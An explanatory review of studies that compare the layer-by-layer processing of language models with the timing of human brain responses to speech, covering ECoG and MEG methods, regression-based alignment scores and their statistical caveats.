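# Evidence that scale and context lead language models to process language in the same order as the human cortex

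## How a language model is compared with a brain

A language model is a computer program that learns to predict the next word of a text. It processes every word in a fixed series of steps, called layers, and each layer produces a numerical description of the word. The human cortex's response to a spoken word also unfolds gradually, over several hundred milliseconds and across several areas. For more than a decade, neuroscientists have given the same stories to people and language models and measured how well the activity inside one predicts the activity inside the other.

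More recent studies compare the order in which models and brains process language. Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, found that a model's early layers best match brain activity around the start of a word, and its late layers best match later activity. Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path*, found the same order in a range of models, and it became clearer as the models grew and received more of the preceding text. How much these results mean depends on how the researchers measure a match.

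### Layers and embeddings

A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text to assign a probability to every possible next word, given the words before it. In an example from *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery*, a trained model might give "never" a high probability after "Better late than". The model learns to do this without being given parts of speech or rules of grammar. It learns to turn the preceding words into a list of numbers from which it can decode the next word. *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models* calls this list a contextual embedding.

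The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks each one up in a table, which supplies a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. This embedding is static, so "bank" gets the same numbers in a story about rivers as in a story about loans. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer then updates the embedding by mixing in information from other words and applying a further nonlinear transformation, and passes the result to the next layer. From the first such layer onwards the embedding is contextual, meaning that the numbers for "bank" depend on the words around it. The model turns the output of its last layer into probabilities for the next word.

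Language models differ in their number of layers, so researchers compare them by relative depth, which is a layer's position as a share of the whole stack. GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model used throughout this literature, has 48 layers and represents each word with 1,600 numbers per layer. The version of Meta's Llama 2 that Goldstein and colleagues used has 32 layers. Layer 24 of GPT-2 XL and layer 16 of Llama 2 are therefore both at 50% relative depth.

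The experimenter also chooses the context length, which is how much preceding text the model receives. A listener has not yet heard the later words, so a fair comparison keeps them from the model too. Caucheteux and King (2022), in *Brains and algorithms partially converge in natural language processing*, give the example of "The cat is on the mat", where they compare the brain's response to "on" with the model's activity after it receives only "The cat is on".

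### Recording the brain

Researchers can read every number in every layer of a model, but to measure a living brain they have to choose between instruments that each miss much of its activity.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures blood oxygen, which changes after nerve cells have been active. It covers the whole brain in small cubes called voxels, a few millimetres across, but the blood responds slowly, peaking about six seconds after the stimulus. Toneva and Wehbe (2019), in *Interpreting and improving natural-language processing (in machines)*, used recordings in which a new word appeared every half-second and the scanner took one image every two seconds, so each image covered four words. Analysts account for the delay by using regression to find the best combination of several copies of the model's activity, each shifted by a different number of seconds. This method shows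 where a response occurred but cannot distinguish a response at 200 milliseconds from one at 400.

Magnetoencephalography (MEG) measures the faint magnetic fields that neural activity produces outside the skull. It can take a thousand measurements a second, more than enough to follow the brain's response to a single word. However, it locates the source of a signal only to within centimetres, and it largely misses activity deep in the brain.

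Electrocorticography (ECoG) measures the timing and location of brain activity precisely because the electrodes lie directly on the surface of the brain. But only patients who need the operation for medical reasons, usually epilepsy, can take part, and their doctors decide where the electrodes go. Goldstein and colleagues had 1,339 electrodes in nine patients, but their analysis used only six at the temporal pole, the front tip of the temporal lobe.

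### The linear comparison

There is no reason to expect a particular number in a language model, such as the 700th in layer 12, to track a particular brain sensor. Researchers therefore estimate a linear map, a table of weights that converts one set of measurements into the other, and then test how well it works on words that weren't used to estimate it.

The researchers note when each word in the recording begins and cut out the brain activity around it. Raugel and colleagues keep the signal from 2.5 seconds before the word to 3 seconds after. They then pick one lag, say 400 milliseconds after the start of the word, and collect the brain activity at that lag for all words into a matrix X, with one row per word and one column per sensor. A second matrix, Y, holds the model's embeddings of the same words at one layer, also with one row per word.

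Embeddings are long, and their length differs from model to model. Goldstein and colleagues and Raugel and colleagues both use principal component analysis to shorten each embedding to 50 numbers, which are its values along the 50 directions in which embeddings vary most from word to word. This lets them compare small and large models using the same number of values, but it discards whatever varies little across words, even if the brain represents it.

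Next comes the fit. Most of the studies use ridge regression, which looks for the weights W that minimise

‖Y − XW‖² + λ‖W‖²

where the double bars with the square mean the sum of the squares of all entries. The first term is the prediction error. The second is a penalty on large weights, and the number λ sets how much it counts. With λ at zero this is ordinary regression, and as λ grows the weights shrink towards zero. The minimum has an exact solution:

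W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY

Here Xᵀ is X with rows and columns exchanged, and I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The penalty matters because neighbouring sensors record nearly the same signal. Many different sets of weights then fit the training words about equally well, including some that put a huge positive weight on one sensor and a huge negative weight on its neighbour. Such extreme weights mostly fit noise. If v is the total squared variation of the data along some direction, ridge regression multiplies the unpenalized weight in that direction by v/(v + λ). The weight therefore barely changes when v is much larger than λ and shrinks nearly to zero when v is much smaller. Raugel and colleagues try values of λ from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁸ and use the data to choose among them.

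Even a penalised regression can score well on the words it was fitted to, so a fair estimate of accuracy needs data that were not used in the fit, as Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant (2025) explain in *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*. Researchers divide the words into folds (five for Raugel and colleagues, ten for Goldstein and colleagues), fit the regression on all but one, predict the one left out, and repeat until each fold has been left out once. The correlation between predicted and real values on the held-out words is the alignment score, which many papers call the brain score. Nearby words share a topic and much of their context, so a shuffled split, which places test words among their neighbours in the training data, can inflate the score. Caucheteux and King kept blocks of five sentences together. A contiguous split goes further and holds out an unbroken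 stretch of the stimulus.

The correlations are small. In Caucheteux and King's data, a middle layer of a trained model reached an average correlation of 0.048 for fMRI and 0.041 for MEG. A single response to a single word is very noisy, so researchers also estimate a noise ceiling, the best score the data would allow. Caucheteux and King estimated it by predicting each person's brain responses from those of the other participants, and got 0.060 for fMRI and 0.020 for MEG. The model's MEG score was higher than the ceiling, so this kind of ceiling is a rough estimate, not a true upper limit.

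Studies run the regression in either direction. In *Deep Neural Networks and Brain Alignment*, Oota, Chen and colleagues (2023) call predicting the brain from the model "encoding" and predicting the stimulus or its embedding from the brain "decoding". Encoding is more common. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 recent fMRI studies and found that 22 used it. Goldstein and colleagues also predict the brain from the model. Raugel and colleagues predict the model from the brain, so the brain is the input in the formula above.

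The direction of prediction affects what a score means. An encoding model, which predicts the brain from the embedding, gives each voxel or electrode its own score, so the scores can be mapped. It can also give no weight to anything in the embedding that the brain lacks, without lowering the score. When the brain has to predict the embedding, surplus information in the model lowers the score, while brain activity unrelated to language lowers it less because the regression can give that activity little weight. The two directions can give different results in practice. *Bidirectional representational alignment between biological and artificial neural networks* (2026) reports that changing the geometry of a network's representations during training narrowed the gap between the two directions, mainly by making the network easier to predict from the brain. An alignment score from Goldstein and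 colleagues and one from Raugel and colleagues are therefore not on the same scale, though both teams can test at which lag a layer's score peaks.

### What a match can mean

Papers in this field make three claims that are easy to confuse. The most modest is that the model and the brain hold similar information. If a layer predicts activity in a brain area on new words, then that area contains some of the same information as the layer, in a form that a weighted sum can read out. This is easy to show. Caucheteux and King found that even untrained models, which have the usual architecture but random weights, scored 0.019 in fMRI and 0.018 in MEG. A random network still carries information about which word it received and the word's position in the sentence, and brain activity varies with both. Embeddings even predicted activity in early visual cortex in people who were reading, probably because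 a word's position in a sentence correlates with what is on the screen.

Hierarchy alignment is the stronger claim that the depth of the best-matching layer follows the order of cortical areas along the processing pathway. Shallow layers should best match areas early in the pathway, near the input from the ears or eyes, and deep layers should best match later areas, which combine words into meanings. Testing this requires good spatial resolution, which fMRI and ECoG provide. The claim can be false even when every layer predicts every area well above chance.

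The central claim of the recent work is that deeper layers best match the brain at later lags. Researchers usually summarise this with the temporal score, the correlation between a layer's depth and the lag at which it best matches the brain. Only MEG and ECoG are fast enough to test the claim. This claim goes furthest because it concerns the order in which the brain produces its representations and not only where they end up, but it does not imply the claim about areas. Goldstein and colleagues found an order in time within a single region of the frontal lobe, where a sequence of areas could not be responsible.

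Even a perfect match in the order of processing would not show that the model and the brain run the same algorithm. A clerk adding on paper and a mechanical adding machine both produce the units of a sum first, then the tens, then the hundreds, so someone who recorded only the order of the digits could not tell which method produced them. Systems that process language by different mechanisms would probably also share an order, because each has to identify a word before it can work out what the word contributes to the sentence. Raugel and colleagues describe a shared "computational path", a phrase that is accurate if it means only the order of representations.

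A good linear fit is weak evidence that two systems compute the same function, and weaker evidence that they use the same procedure. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) studies deep linear networks, which are simple enough to analyse exactly, and shows that what a network computes and how its hidden layers represent the input can vary independently. In its simulations, how well one network linearly predicted another depended mostly on whether each network's hidden layer also carried input irrelevant to the task, not on whether the two networks computed the same function.

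The known differences between language models and the brain are large. A transformer can process hundreds or thousands of words in parallel, while the brain takes in speech largely one word at a time. The model processes language through a stack of separate layers, whereas Goldstein and colleagues observed a sequence of steps over time within one patch of cortex. They suggest that recurrent networks, which apply the same machinery repeatedly over time, may be closer to what the cortex does. They also estimate that these models are trained on text equivalent to hundreds or thousands of years of human listening.

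### History: the work before 2023

The method is older than modern language models. *From Language to Language-ish* (2020) recounts that in 2008 Tom Mitchell and colleagues used linear regression to predict fMRI responses to single concrete nouns from the words that tend to occur near those nouns. Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth (2018) added context by using embeddings from an LSTM, a recurrent network that reads word by word. These predicted fMRI responses to spoken stories significantly better than static embeddings had. According to *Data-driven models and computational tools for neurolinguistics* (2020), short contexts worked best for auditory cortex and long contexts for higher language areas, while the choice of layer made little difference. Toneva and Wehbe then compared four models with recordings of people reading a chapter of *Harry Potter*, eight in fMRI and three in MEG. In the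 three models with several layers, the middle layers predicted fMRI activity best once the context exceeded 15 words. The deepest layers improved sharply over the first ten words or so and then got worse. Toneva and Wehbe also warned against ranking different networks by their scores, and varied one factor at a time within a single network, which later studies of scale have not always been able to do.

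*The neural architecture of language* (Schrimpf, Blank and colleagues, 2021) widened the comparison to 43 models and three datasets, two from fMRI and one from ECoG. Intermediate layers again predicted brain activity best, larger models did so better than smaller ones, and models that predicted the next word well tended to predict brain activity well too (r = 0.44). The paper's best-known finding is that the top models explain nearly 100% of the explainable variance in two of the datasets, relative to noise ceilings of r = 0.32 and 0.17. On the third dataset, of people listening to stories, GPT-2 XL reached 32% of the ceiling.

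Forty-three ready-made models differ in size, design and training data, so their ranking cannot show which of these matters. Caucheteux and King trained 36 transformers on the same Dutch Wikipedia text, saved each at about 100 points during training, and compared them with fMRI and MEG recordings from 102 people who read isolated sentences. In fMRI, middle layers had alignment scores 0.031 higher than the input layer and 0.011 higher than the output layer, and MEG showed smaller gaps in the same direction. Alignment scores depended most on how well a model predicted words, though the best predictors scored somewhat lower than slightly weaker ones. The MEG data also gave early evidence about the order of processing. A description of the word's visual form matched best at about 100 milliseconds, the static embedding added most at about 400, and the middle layer added most at about one second.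 This evidence covers only three points in time, and one of them comes from a separate vision network. The middle layers' higher scores do not establish the rest of the sequence, because a layer can match the brain better than its neighbours at every lag and still peak before or after them.

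## Layer order and response timing in intracranial recordings

Goldstein and colleagues used ECoG recordings from nine epilepsy patients to find out when each layer of a language model best matches brain activity. The patients listened to a 30-minute podcast of about 5,000 words. The researchers measured the strength of each electrode's signal between 70 and 200 hertz, which rises and falls with the firing of nearby neurons.

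They kept 160 electrodes in the left hemisphere whose activity they could predict from static embeddings. Choosing electrodes with GPT-2 XL itself would have been circular, since they wanted to test whether activity at those electrodes follows GPT-2 XL's layers. The main analysis used 93 of the 160, in four regions along the pathway for understanding speech:

- 28 in the middle superior temporal gyrus, close to the early auditory cortex
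- 13 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus, further forward on the same ridge
- 46 in the inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area
- 6 at the temporal pole

Seven of the nine patients had electrodes in at least one of these regions.

For each word, the researchers gave GPT-2 XL up to 1,023 preceding words and took each layer's embedding at the last of them. In "The cat is on the mat", the embedding for "mat" therefore comes from the second "the", before the model receives "mat". Early layers mostly represent the last word received, and late layers mostly represent the model's prediction of the next one.

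The team then fitted a separate regression for every electrode, layer and lag. The 48 layers and the lags, which ran from -2,000 to +2,000 milliseconds in steps of 25, gave 7,728 alignment scores per electrode. The team averaged the scores over the electrodes in each region and calculated the region's temporal score, which they call the lag-layer correlation.

### The order of the peaks

All 48 layers predicted activity in the inferior frontal gyrus, layer 22 most accurately. Prediction accuracy peaked first for layer 5, then for layer 25, then for layer 45, and the temporal score over all layers was 0.85. The score was 0.92 in the anterior superior temporal gyrus and 0.93 at the temporal pole, but the middle superior temporal gyrus showed no clear order. The pattern also held for Llama 2.

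These scores come from the 1,709 words that GPT-2 XL ranked as the most likely next word, about 36% of the total. Goldstein and colleagues also analysed 1,808 words that were not among the model's top five guesses. The preprint *The temporal structure of language processing in the human brain* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2023) also reports scores for all words combined. In the table below, the value for predicted words in the middle superior temporal gyrus is a rank correlation, and the rest are ordinary correlations.

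| Region | Electrodes | Predicted words | Unpredicted words | All words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle superior temporal gyrus | 28 | -0.24 | -0.10 | 0.56 |
| Anterior superior temporal gyrus | 13 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
| Inferior frontal gyrus | 46 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Temporal pole | 6 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.75 |

Only the inferior frontal gyrus has a strong order in every column. In the anterior superior temporal gyrus the order disappears for unpredicted words. The middle superior temporal gyrus has a score of 0.56 for all words, which makes it less certain that the order is absent near the auditory cortex. *Author Correction* (Goldstein, Ham and colleagues, 2026) fixed coloured plots that the journal had rendered incorrectly in the figure comparing the four regions. The results did not change.

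A temporal score of 0.85 does not by itself show that the layers peak in a gradual sequence. If the first 24 layers all peaked at 0 milliseconds and the last 24 at 300, the score would be 0.87. The separate peaks of layers 5, 25 and 45 suggest a more gradual sequence, although some groups of layers peak at the same lag. The researchers averaged the signal over a 200-millisecond window before fitting, which may have blurred timing differences within these groups. In the preprint, they repeated the analysis with windows of 50, 100 and 300 milliseconds, and the correlations stayed above 0.75.

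They also checked whether the other layers predict brain activity only because they resemble layer 22. They removed from each embedding the part that pointed in the same direction as layer 22's embedding of the same word, and the layer order in the inferior frontal gyrus remained.

### How strong the statistical evidence is

The p-value for the inferior frontal gyrus is below one in a trillion, but it was calculated as if the 48 layers were independent observations. Each layer of GPT-2 XL adds an update to the output of the layer before it, so neighbouring layers have similar embeddings and tend to peak at similar lags. *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation* (Afyouni, Smith and Nichols, 2019) describes the same problem in brain-imaging time series, where dependence between neighbouring points reduces the effective number of observations.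 Nobody has worked out the effective number for these layers. If it were six, a correlation of 0.85 would have a p-value of about 0.03.

Goldstein and colleagues also ran a permutation test, shuffling the layer numbers 100,000 times and comparing the real correlation with the shuffled ones. This does not solve the problem, because shuffling destroys the similarity between neighbouring points, as Yuan and Shou (2024) explain in *A rigorous and versatile statistical test for correlations between stationary time series*. The shuffled correlations are then often too weak, so the test gives too many false positives. In the podcast data, it gave p < 0.02 even for the middle superior temporal gyrus, where Goldstein and colleagues saw no obvious order.

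Peak lags that drift smoothly from layer to layer, for any reason, will often correlate strongly with layer number, positively or negatively. A drift in the same direction at many electrodes and in many patients would be better evidence. Goldstein and colleagues tested for this with a linear mixed model, a regression that predicts the peak lag from the layer and the region, with a separate baseline and slope for each electrode and each patient. The average effect of layer was significant (p < 0.001). The preprint's mixed model allowed for differences between electrodes but not between patients, so it could not rule out that one patient with many electrodes produced the effect.

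The mixed model is the best statistical evidence in the study, but it still treats the layers within an electrode as independent apart from their shared baseline and slope. It also estimates one average slope for all four regions, so it does not confirm the order in any single region. Every patient heard the same podcast, so a peculiarity of its 5,000 words would affect all of them, and adding patients would not remove that effect.

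### Peaks before the word begins

Some layers match brain activity best before word onset. At the temporal pole, layer 1's match peaked about 100 milliseconds before onset, which could mean that the brain had anticipated the word. The same group had argued for anticipation in *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, where static embeddings predicted brain activity up to 800 milliseconds before onset.

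But a simpler explanation is that layer 1's early peak may just be the brain's ordinary response to the previous word. Layer 1 mostly describes that word because of how the researchers extracted the embeddings. Five thousand words in 30 minutes is one word every 360 milliseconds on average, so 100 milliseconds before one word starts is about 260 milliseconds after the previous one started.

Goldstein and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate anticipation from leftover activity, because a contextual embedding contains information about both the earlier text and what is likely to follow. Neighbouring words also share information. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding*, found that because of this overlap, a word's embedding can partly predict the podcast's audio from before the word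 is spoken. The negative lags therefore can't show that the brain predicts upcoming words. The order of the peaks could still be real if it reflects more than the change from one word to the next.

### Do the layers only blend two words?

The main rival account holds that the order reflects only a shift from representing the previous word to representing the current one. Suppose the first layer represents the previous word, the last layer represents the current word, and the layers between them mix the two in changing proportions. Brain activity also makes this shift over time. Early layers would then match early activity and late layers would match late activity, even if the model and the brain shared no intermediate processing steps.

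To test this, Goldstein and colleagues built artificial layers, or pseudo-layers, that are nothing but mixtures. With e₁ as the embedding from the first layer and e₄₈ as the embedding from the last, each pseudo-layer is

e(α) = (1 − α)e₁ + αe₄₈

where α is the share of the last layer and lies between 0 and 1. They generated about 1,000 such mixtures and drew 46 at random. They sorted these by α, placed them between the real first and last layers, and calculated the temporal score of the resulting stack. They did this 10,000 times. GPT-2 XL's real layers had a significantly higher temporal score than the pseudo-layers (p < 0.01).

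So a simple linear blend doesn't account for the full strength of the order. But 46 random draws from 1,000 mixtures will nearly always be spread fairly evenly between the two ends. A real model might blend unevenly, for example by keeping the previous word almost unchanged through many layers and then switching quickly. The control rarely includes stacks like that, so it provides little evidence about them.

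The results for unpredicted words are separate evidence against the blending account. The preprint reports that in the inferior frontal gyrus, the early layers peaked around word onset when GPT-2 XL had predicted the word, but about 300 milliseconds after onset when it had not. The shift was significant for nine of the first twelve layers. If early layers matched the brain only through the brain's response to the previous word, it is hard to see why an unexpected next word would delay their peaks so much. Goldstein and colleagues suggest that the delay may reflect extra processing after a failed prediction.

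### Comparison with hand-built linguistic features

Linguists traditionally divide language into levels: sounds, the smallest meaningful parts of words, grammar and meaning. These levels also form a sequence, so they might follow the timing of the brain as well as a model's layers do. Goldstein and colleagues built one set of numbers per word for each level:

- **Phonemes:** 33 yes-or-no features for each speech sound, such as whether it is voiced, with room for 17 sounds per word.
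- **Morphemes:** which of the podcast's 1,042 meaningful word parts the word contains, and in what order.
- **Syntax:** the grammatical category of the word and of certain related words in the sentence's parse tree.
- **Semantics:** 96 numbers from spaCy, a language-processing program trained to recognise names of people, places and other entities.

The researchers reduced each set to 50 numbers, as they had with the embeddings, and ran the same analysis. The hand-built features predicted brain activity, but less well than the language model did, and their peaks showed no significant order (p > 0.1).

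The linguistic features' weaker predictions are informative, though the comparison is uneven because GPT-2 XL could use up to 1,023 words of context, while the phoneme and morpheme features describe a single word. The missing order is much weaker evidence, because a correlation over four levels has to exceed 0.95 to reach p < 0.05 in a two-sided test, whereas GPT-2 XL had 48 layers with which to show a trend. The semantic features also come from a trained neural network, so the study does not cleanly compare symbolic linguistics with machine learning. Goldstein and colleagues note that other versions of the linguistic features might do better, and they released the data so that others can try. *The “Podcast” ECoG dataset for modeling neural activity during natural language comprehension* (Zada, Nastase and colleagues, 2025) describes the public recordings.

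### Successive steps within one area

Goldstein and colleagues found that the peak lags of the 48 layers spread further apart along the pathway. The standard deviation of the lags was larger in the anterior than in the middle superior temporal gyrus, and larger still at the temporal pole, where the peaks of layers 1 and 48 were more than 500 milliseconds apart. The researchers connect this with earlier findings that areas further along the pathway combine information over longer stretches of speech. An area that works on a longer timescale would take longer to go through the same series of representations.

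Noise could also widen the spread, especially at the temporal pole, which had only six electrodes. But noise would scatter the peaks at random, and the peaks there were almost perfectly in layer order (rank correlation 0.96). The tests of the difference in spread again treat the layers as independent, so their p-values are also too low.

The recordings give little support to hierarchy alignment, in which deeper layers match later areas. Intermediate layers predicted activity best in all four regions, and the whole sequence of peaks occurred within the inferior frontal gyrus. Its two main subregions had nearly the same average peak time, 155 and 152 milliseconds, so there was no sign that one passes its results to the other. The preprint also reports a significant effect of layer when the researchers analysed this region's electrodes individually, so averaging over electrodes that respond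 at different times doesn't explain the sequence.

Goldstein and colleagues propose that a single cortical area may work like a recurrent network, carrying out over time the steps that a transformer carries out across its layers. Each pass through the network could correspond to one layer, and an electrode above that area would record the passes one after another.

They leave two other explanations open. Connections within the inferior frontal gyrus might form something like a stack of layers, or distant areas might send their results to it at different times. The recordings cannot distinguish between these, because each electrode contact is about two millimetres wide and picks up the combined activity of many neurons. Comparing the brain with recurrent language models would be a more direct test of whether the order depends on a transformer's stack of layers. Because GPT-2 XL and Llama 2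 are both transformers, Raugel and colleagues included recurrent models when they looked for the same order in MEG.

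## An MEG study of 22 models: measuring the order of processing

Goldstein and colleagues tested two transformers on half an hour of speech. Raugel and colleagues tested whether other models show the same order, and whether it depends on a model's architecture, its size or the amount of text it receives. They used MEG recordings of people listening to about ten hours of audiobooks. They count 17 models in the conference abstract and 22 in the preprint. Nine make up the main comparison, and eight belong to the Pythia family, whose members differ only in size. The preprint's other five are three models that process their input in both directions and two very large language models.

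### Three listeners and ten Sherlock Holmes stories

*A 10-hour within-participant magnetoencephalography narrative dataset to test models of language comprehension* (Armeni, Güçlü and colleagues, 2022) describes the recordings, which are public. Three native English speakers listened to ten stories from *The Adventures of Sherlock Holmes*, one per session, on separate days. The listeners wore fitted head casts, which kept head movement below a millimetre, and answered a comprehension question after each part of a story. The scanner had 275 sensors and took 1,200 measurements a second. Software matched the audio to the text to find when each word began.

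Raugel and colleagues report a dataset of about 270,000 words, which seems to be the total across three people who heard the same stories. Schönmann and colleagues counted 85,719 words per listener in the same recordings. d'Ascoli, Bel and colleagues (2025), in *Towards decoding individual words from non-invasive brain recordings*, counted 247,000 for all three listeners, with a vocabulary of about 7,300 words. The language models therefore processed fewer than 100,000 words of text, with roughly three times as many brain responses.

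The dataset has only three listeners, but the regression has to be fitted separately for each person, so many hours of recordings from one person are more useful than a few minutes from many. Armeni and colleagues warn that the dataset is not well suited to drawing conclusions about people in general and suggest combining it with a larger one for that purpose. Raugel and colleagues list the small number of listeners among their study's main limitations. They found similar results in each listener, so the order is probably not peculiar to one person, but they could not estimate how much it varies from person to person.

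### From recordings to alignment scores

Raugel and colleagues kept frequencies between 0.1 and 20 hertz and reduced the signal to 30 measurements a second. Their main analysis covers only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, which carry most of the meaning of a sentence, but they found the same pattern when they included all words.

Each model received 50 words of context, except in the experiments that varied this number. The researchers took nine layers from each model, evenly spaced between 10% and 90% of its depth, and fitted a ridge regression from the MEG sensors to the shortened embeddings for every layer and lag. With about 165 lags per layer, this gives about 1,500 alignment scores for each model and listener.

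Nine spaced layers include fewer near-duplicates than the full stack of 48 that Goldstein and colleagues analysed, although neighbouring layers still resemble each other.

### Finding the time of the best match

A layer's alignment score changes with lag and rises around 400 milliseconds after a word starts. This timing is not unusual. When d'Ascoli and colleagues ran a similar regression on nine datasets, some recorded with MEG and some with scalp electrodes, the scores tended to peak within the first 500 milliseconds. They also tried to identify words from the regression's predictions, but even in the best datasets, the correct word was among the top ten of 250 candidates only about 6% of the time, against 4% by chance. A linear map recovers very little about any single word, so a clear curve appears only because the researchers combine tens of thousands of words.

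Such a curve is often nearly flat at the top, so a little noise can move its highest point. Raugel and colleagues therefore use every lag at which the score is close to its maximum. If R(t) is a layer's alignment score at lag t, the peak time is

T = the mean of all lags t at which R(t) ≥ 0.95 × max R

For example, suppose that a layer has these scores and is lower everywhere else:

| Lag (ms) | 367 | 400 | 433 | 467 | 500 | 533 |
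|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.100 | 0.098 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

The maximum score is 0.100, so the threshold is 0.095. The four lags from 400 to 500 milliseconds reach this threshold. Their mean is 450 milliseconds, although the highest score is at 433 milliseconds.

This makes the estimate more stable, but it also makes the peak time depend on the shape of the curve. If two layers begin to match the brain at the same moment but one layer's match fades more slowly, that layer gets a later peak time, so a later peak does not necessarily mean that the match started later.

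### The temporal score

Raugel and colleagues calculate the temporal score as an ordinary (Pearson) correlation over the nine layers. With d for relative depth, t for peak time and bars for averages, the formula is

r = Σ(d − d̄)(t − t̄) / √(Σ(d − d̄)² × Σ(t − t̄)²)

Here is an invented example, with a second version in which all the delays between layers are ten times shorter:

| Relative depth | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
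|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak time (ms) | 380 | 390 | 400 | 410 | 430 | 420 | 450 | 460 | 480 |
| Peak time with shorter delays (ms) | 380 | 381 | 382 | 383 | 385 | 384 | 387 | 388 | 390 |

If the layers are numbered from 1 to 9, the top of the fraction is 720, and the two sums under the root are 60 and about 9,022. This gives r ≈ 0.98, even though the layers at 50% and 60% are in the wrong order.

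The shorter delays give exactly the same score because they make both the top and the bottom of the fraction ten times smaller. The temporal score therefore measures whether the layers peak in order and at even intervals, but not whether the process is spread over 100 milliseconds or 10.

The Pearson correlation, r, depends on how evenly the peaks are spaced as well as on their order. If the first eight layers peaked one millisecond apart, from 400 to 407 milliseconds, and the ninth peaked at 800, the order would be perfect but r would be only 0.56. Goldstein and colleagues also reported a rank correlation, which depends only on the order and would be 1 in this example. Raugel and colleagues report only the Pearson correlation.

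The sampling rate limits how small a delay the analysis can detect. Measurements are 33 milliseconds apart, so when the lags above the threshold form an unbroken run, their mean, the peak time, is either a measured lag or the midpoint between two. The peak time from a single such curve can therefore only change in steps of about 17 milliseconds. Finer differences, like those in the first row of the example, require averaging the peak times of several curves. With the shorter delays in the second row, most layers would share one or two peak times.

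As in the podcast study, a high score does not require a gradual sequence. Here, a single shift of half a sampling interval would produce one. If four layers peaked at 400 milliseconds and the five deeper ones at 417, the temporal score would be 0.87.

### Results for nine models

Seven of the nine models in the main comparison are transformers: GPT-2 XL, three versions of Meta's Llama 3, and one model each from Mistral, Google (Gemma) and Alibaba (Qwen). The other two, Mamba and RecurrentGemma, are recurrent. Raugel and colleagues averaged the peak times over all nine models and found a temporal score of 0.99 (p < 10⁻⁶). Each model's own score was also significant, and the lowest was 0.85, for GPT-2 XL.

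The 0.99 figure is for the average model, and averaging removes much of the irregularity in individual models. Nine models that each scored 0.90, with unrelated errors around the same trend, would also reach about 0.99 after averaging. The errors are probably related, though, because the researchers compared every model with the same three brains. The nine models therefore provide weaker confirmation than nine separate experiments would.

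The p-values have the same weakness as those for the podcast, since they are valid only if a model's layers are independent. If nine layers contained only as much information as five independent ones, the p-value would still be about 0.001 for a score of 0.99, but about 0.07 for a score of 0.85. The average result is therefore much more secure than the result for GPT-2 XL.

Raugel and colleagues say that GPT-2 XL is smaller than the other transformers and lacks their more recent design improvements. Size probably doesn't fully explain its low score, because the smallest Llama and Mamba models scored higher with slightly fewer parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) than GPT-2 XL's roughly 1.5 billion. The low score may also be due to chance, since correlations of 0.85 and 0.95 would not differ significantly with nine layers by the standard test for comparing two correlations. GPT-2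 XL's identical score in the podcast study is a coincidence, because that study used a different instrument and a different choice of layers and words.

The order also appears in vision. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*, compared DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled images, with MEG recordings of four people looking at photographs. They defined peak time as in the language study, to limit noisy estimates, and found a temporal score of 0.96. They predicted the brain from the model, while the language study did the reverse, so a high temporal score doesn't require predicting the model from the brain.

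The MEG results give little information about where in the brain the order arises. The regression for the temporal score combines the sensors into one score per layer and lag for the whole head. The same result could come from a sequence within one area, as Goldstein and colleagues found in the frontal lobe, or from activity that moves from the auditory cortex to other areas. Raugel and colleagues list MEG's coarse localisation among the study's limitations and suggest intracranial recordings to resolve the question.

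### Recurrent and untrained models

A transformer keeps its representations of earlier words and uses them again to process each new word. Raugel and colleagues consider such a large memory implausible in a brain. Mamba, a state-space model, instead compresses all the preceding text into a hidden state of fixed size, which it updates with each new word. RecurrentGemma combines a similar mechanism with attention, which transformers use to access earlier words, but limits attention to a stretch of recent text. Both models processed language in the same order as the cortex.

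So the order does not depend on having the whole text available at once. Raugel and colleagues suggest that it may be independent of architecture, though they note that other designs remain untested. Mamba and RecurrentGemma don't establish this, because although they are recurrent from one word to the next, they still pass every word through a stack of layers. Goldstein and colleagues had proposed that the cortex instead uses a single network that processes the same word repeatedly. To test that idea, researchers would need to compare the brain with successive passes through a model that reuses one layer many times.

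The order disappeared when Raugel and colleagues replaced the trained weights with random ones. This is evidence against the simplest explanation, that any deep network would produce the order just by transforming its input repeatedly. It is not conclusive, because the untrained models also matched brain activity very poorly. When a curve has hardly any peak, its peak time is unreliable, so an order in these models would have been hard to detect even if it existed.

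All nine models learned to predict the next word in human language. Raugel and colleagues leave open whether the order of processing comes from this training task or from the structure of language itself.

### Models that read in both directions

The language models in the main comparison are causal, so their representation of a word can depend on earlier words but not later ones. BERT and RoBERTa, two older transformers, are bidirectional. They learned to fill in missing words from the text on both sides. The third bidirectional model, wav2vec 2.0, learned to fill in missing stretches of speech in sound recordings.

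All three had alignment scores comparable to those of the larger causal models, but their temporal scores were much lower and not significant. This is good evidence that the two scores measure different things, since a model can share about as much information with the brain as another model does and still not produce it in the brain's order. The comparison also avoids the problem with the untrained models, which matched the brain only weakly.

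With nine layers, a correlation must reach about 0.67 to be significant at p < 0.05, so a nonsignificant result does not rule out a moderate order. Raugel and colleagues chose these models to test the effect of direction, reasoning that causal models are closer to a listener who has not yet heard the rest of the sentence. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size. Even the largest standard versions of BERT, RoBERTa and wav2vec 2.0 have fewer than 400 million parameters, while the models in the main comparison have a billion or more. The temporal score also rose with model size in the study, so size could partly explain the missing order. A bidirectional model with several billion parameters would help separate the effects of direction and size, but the study did not include one.

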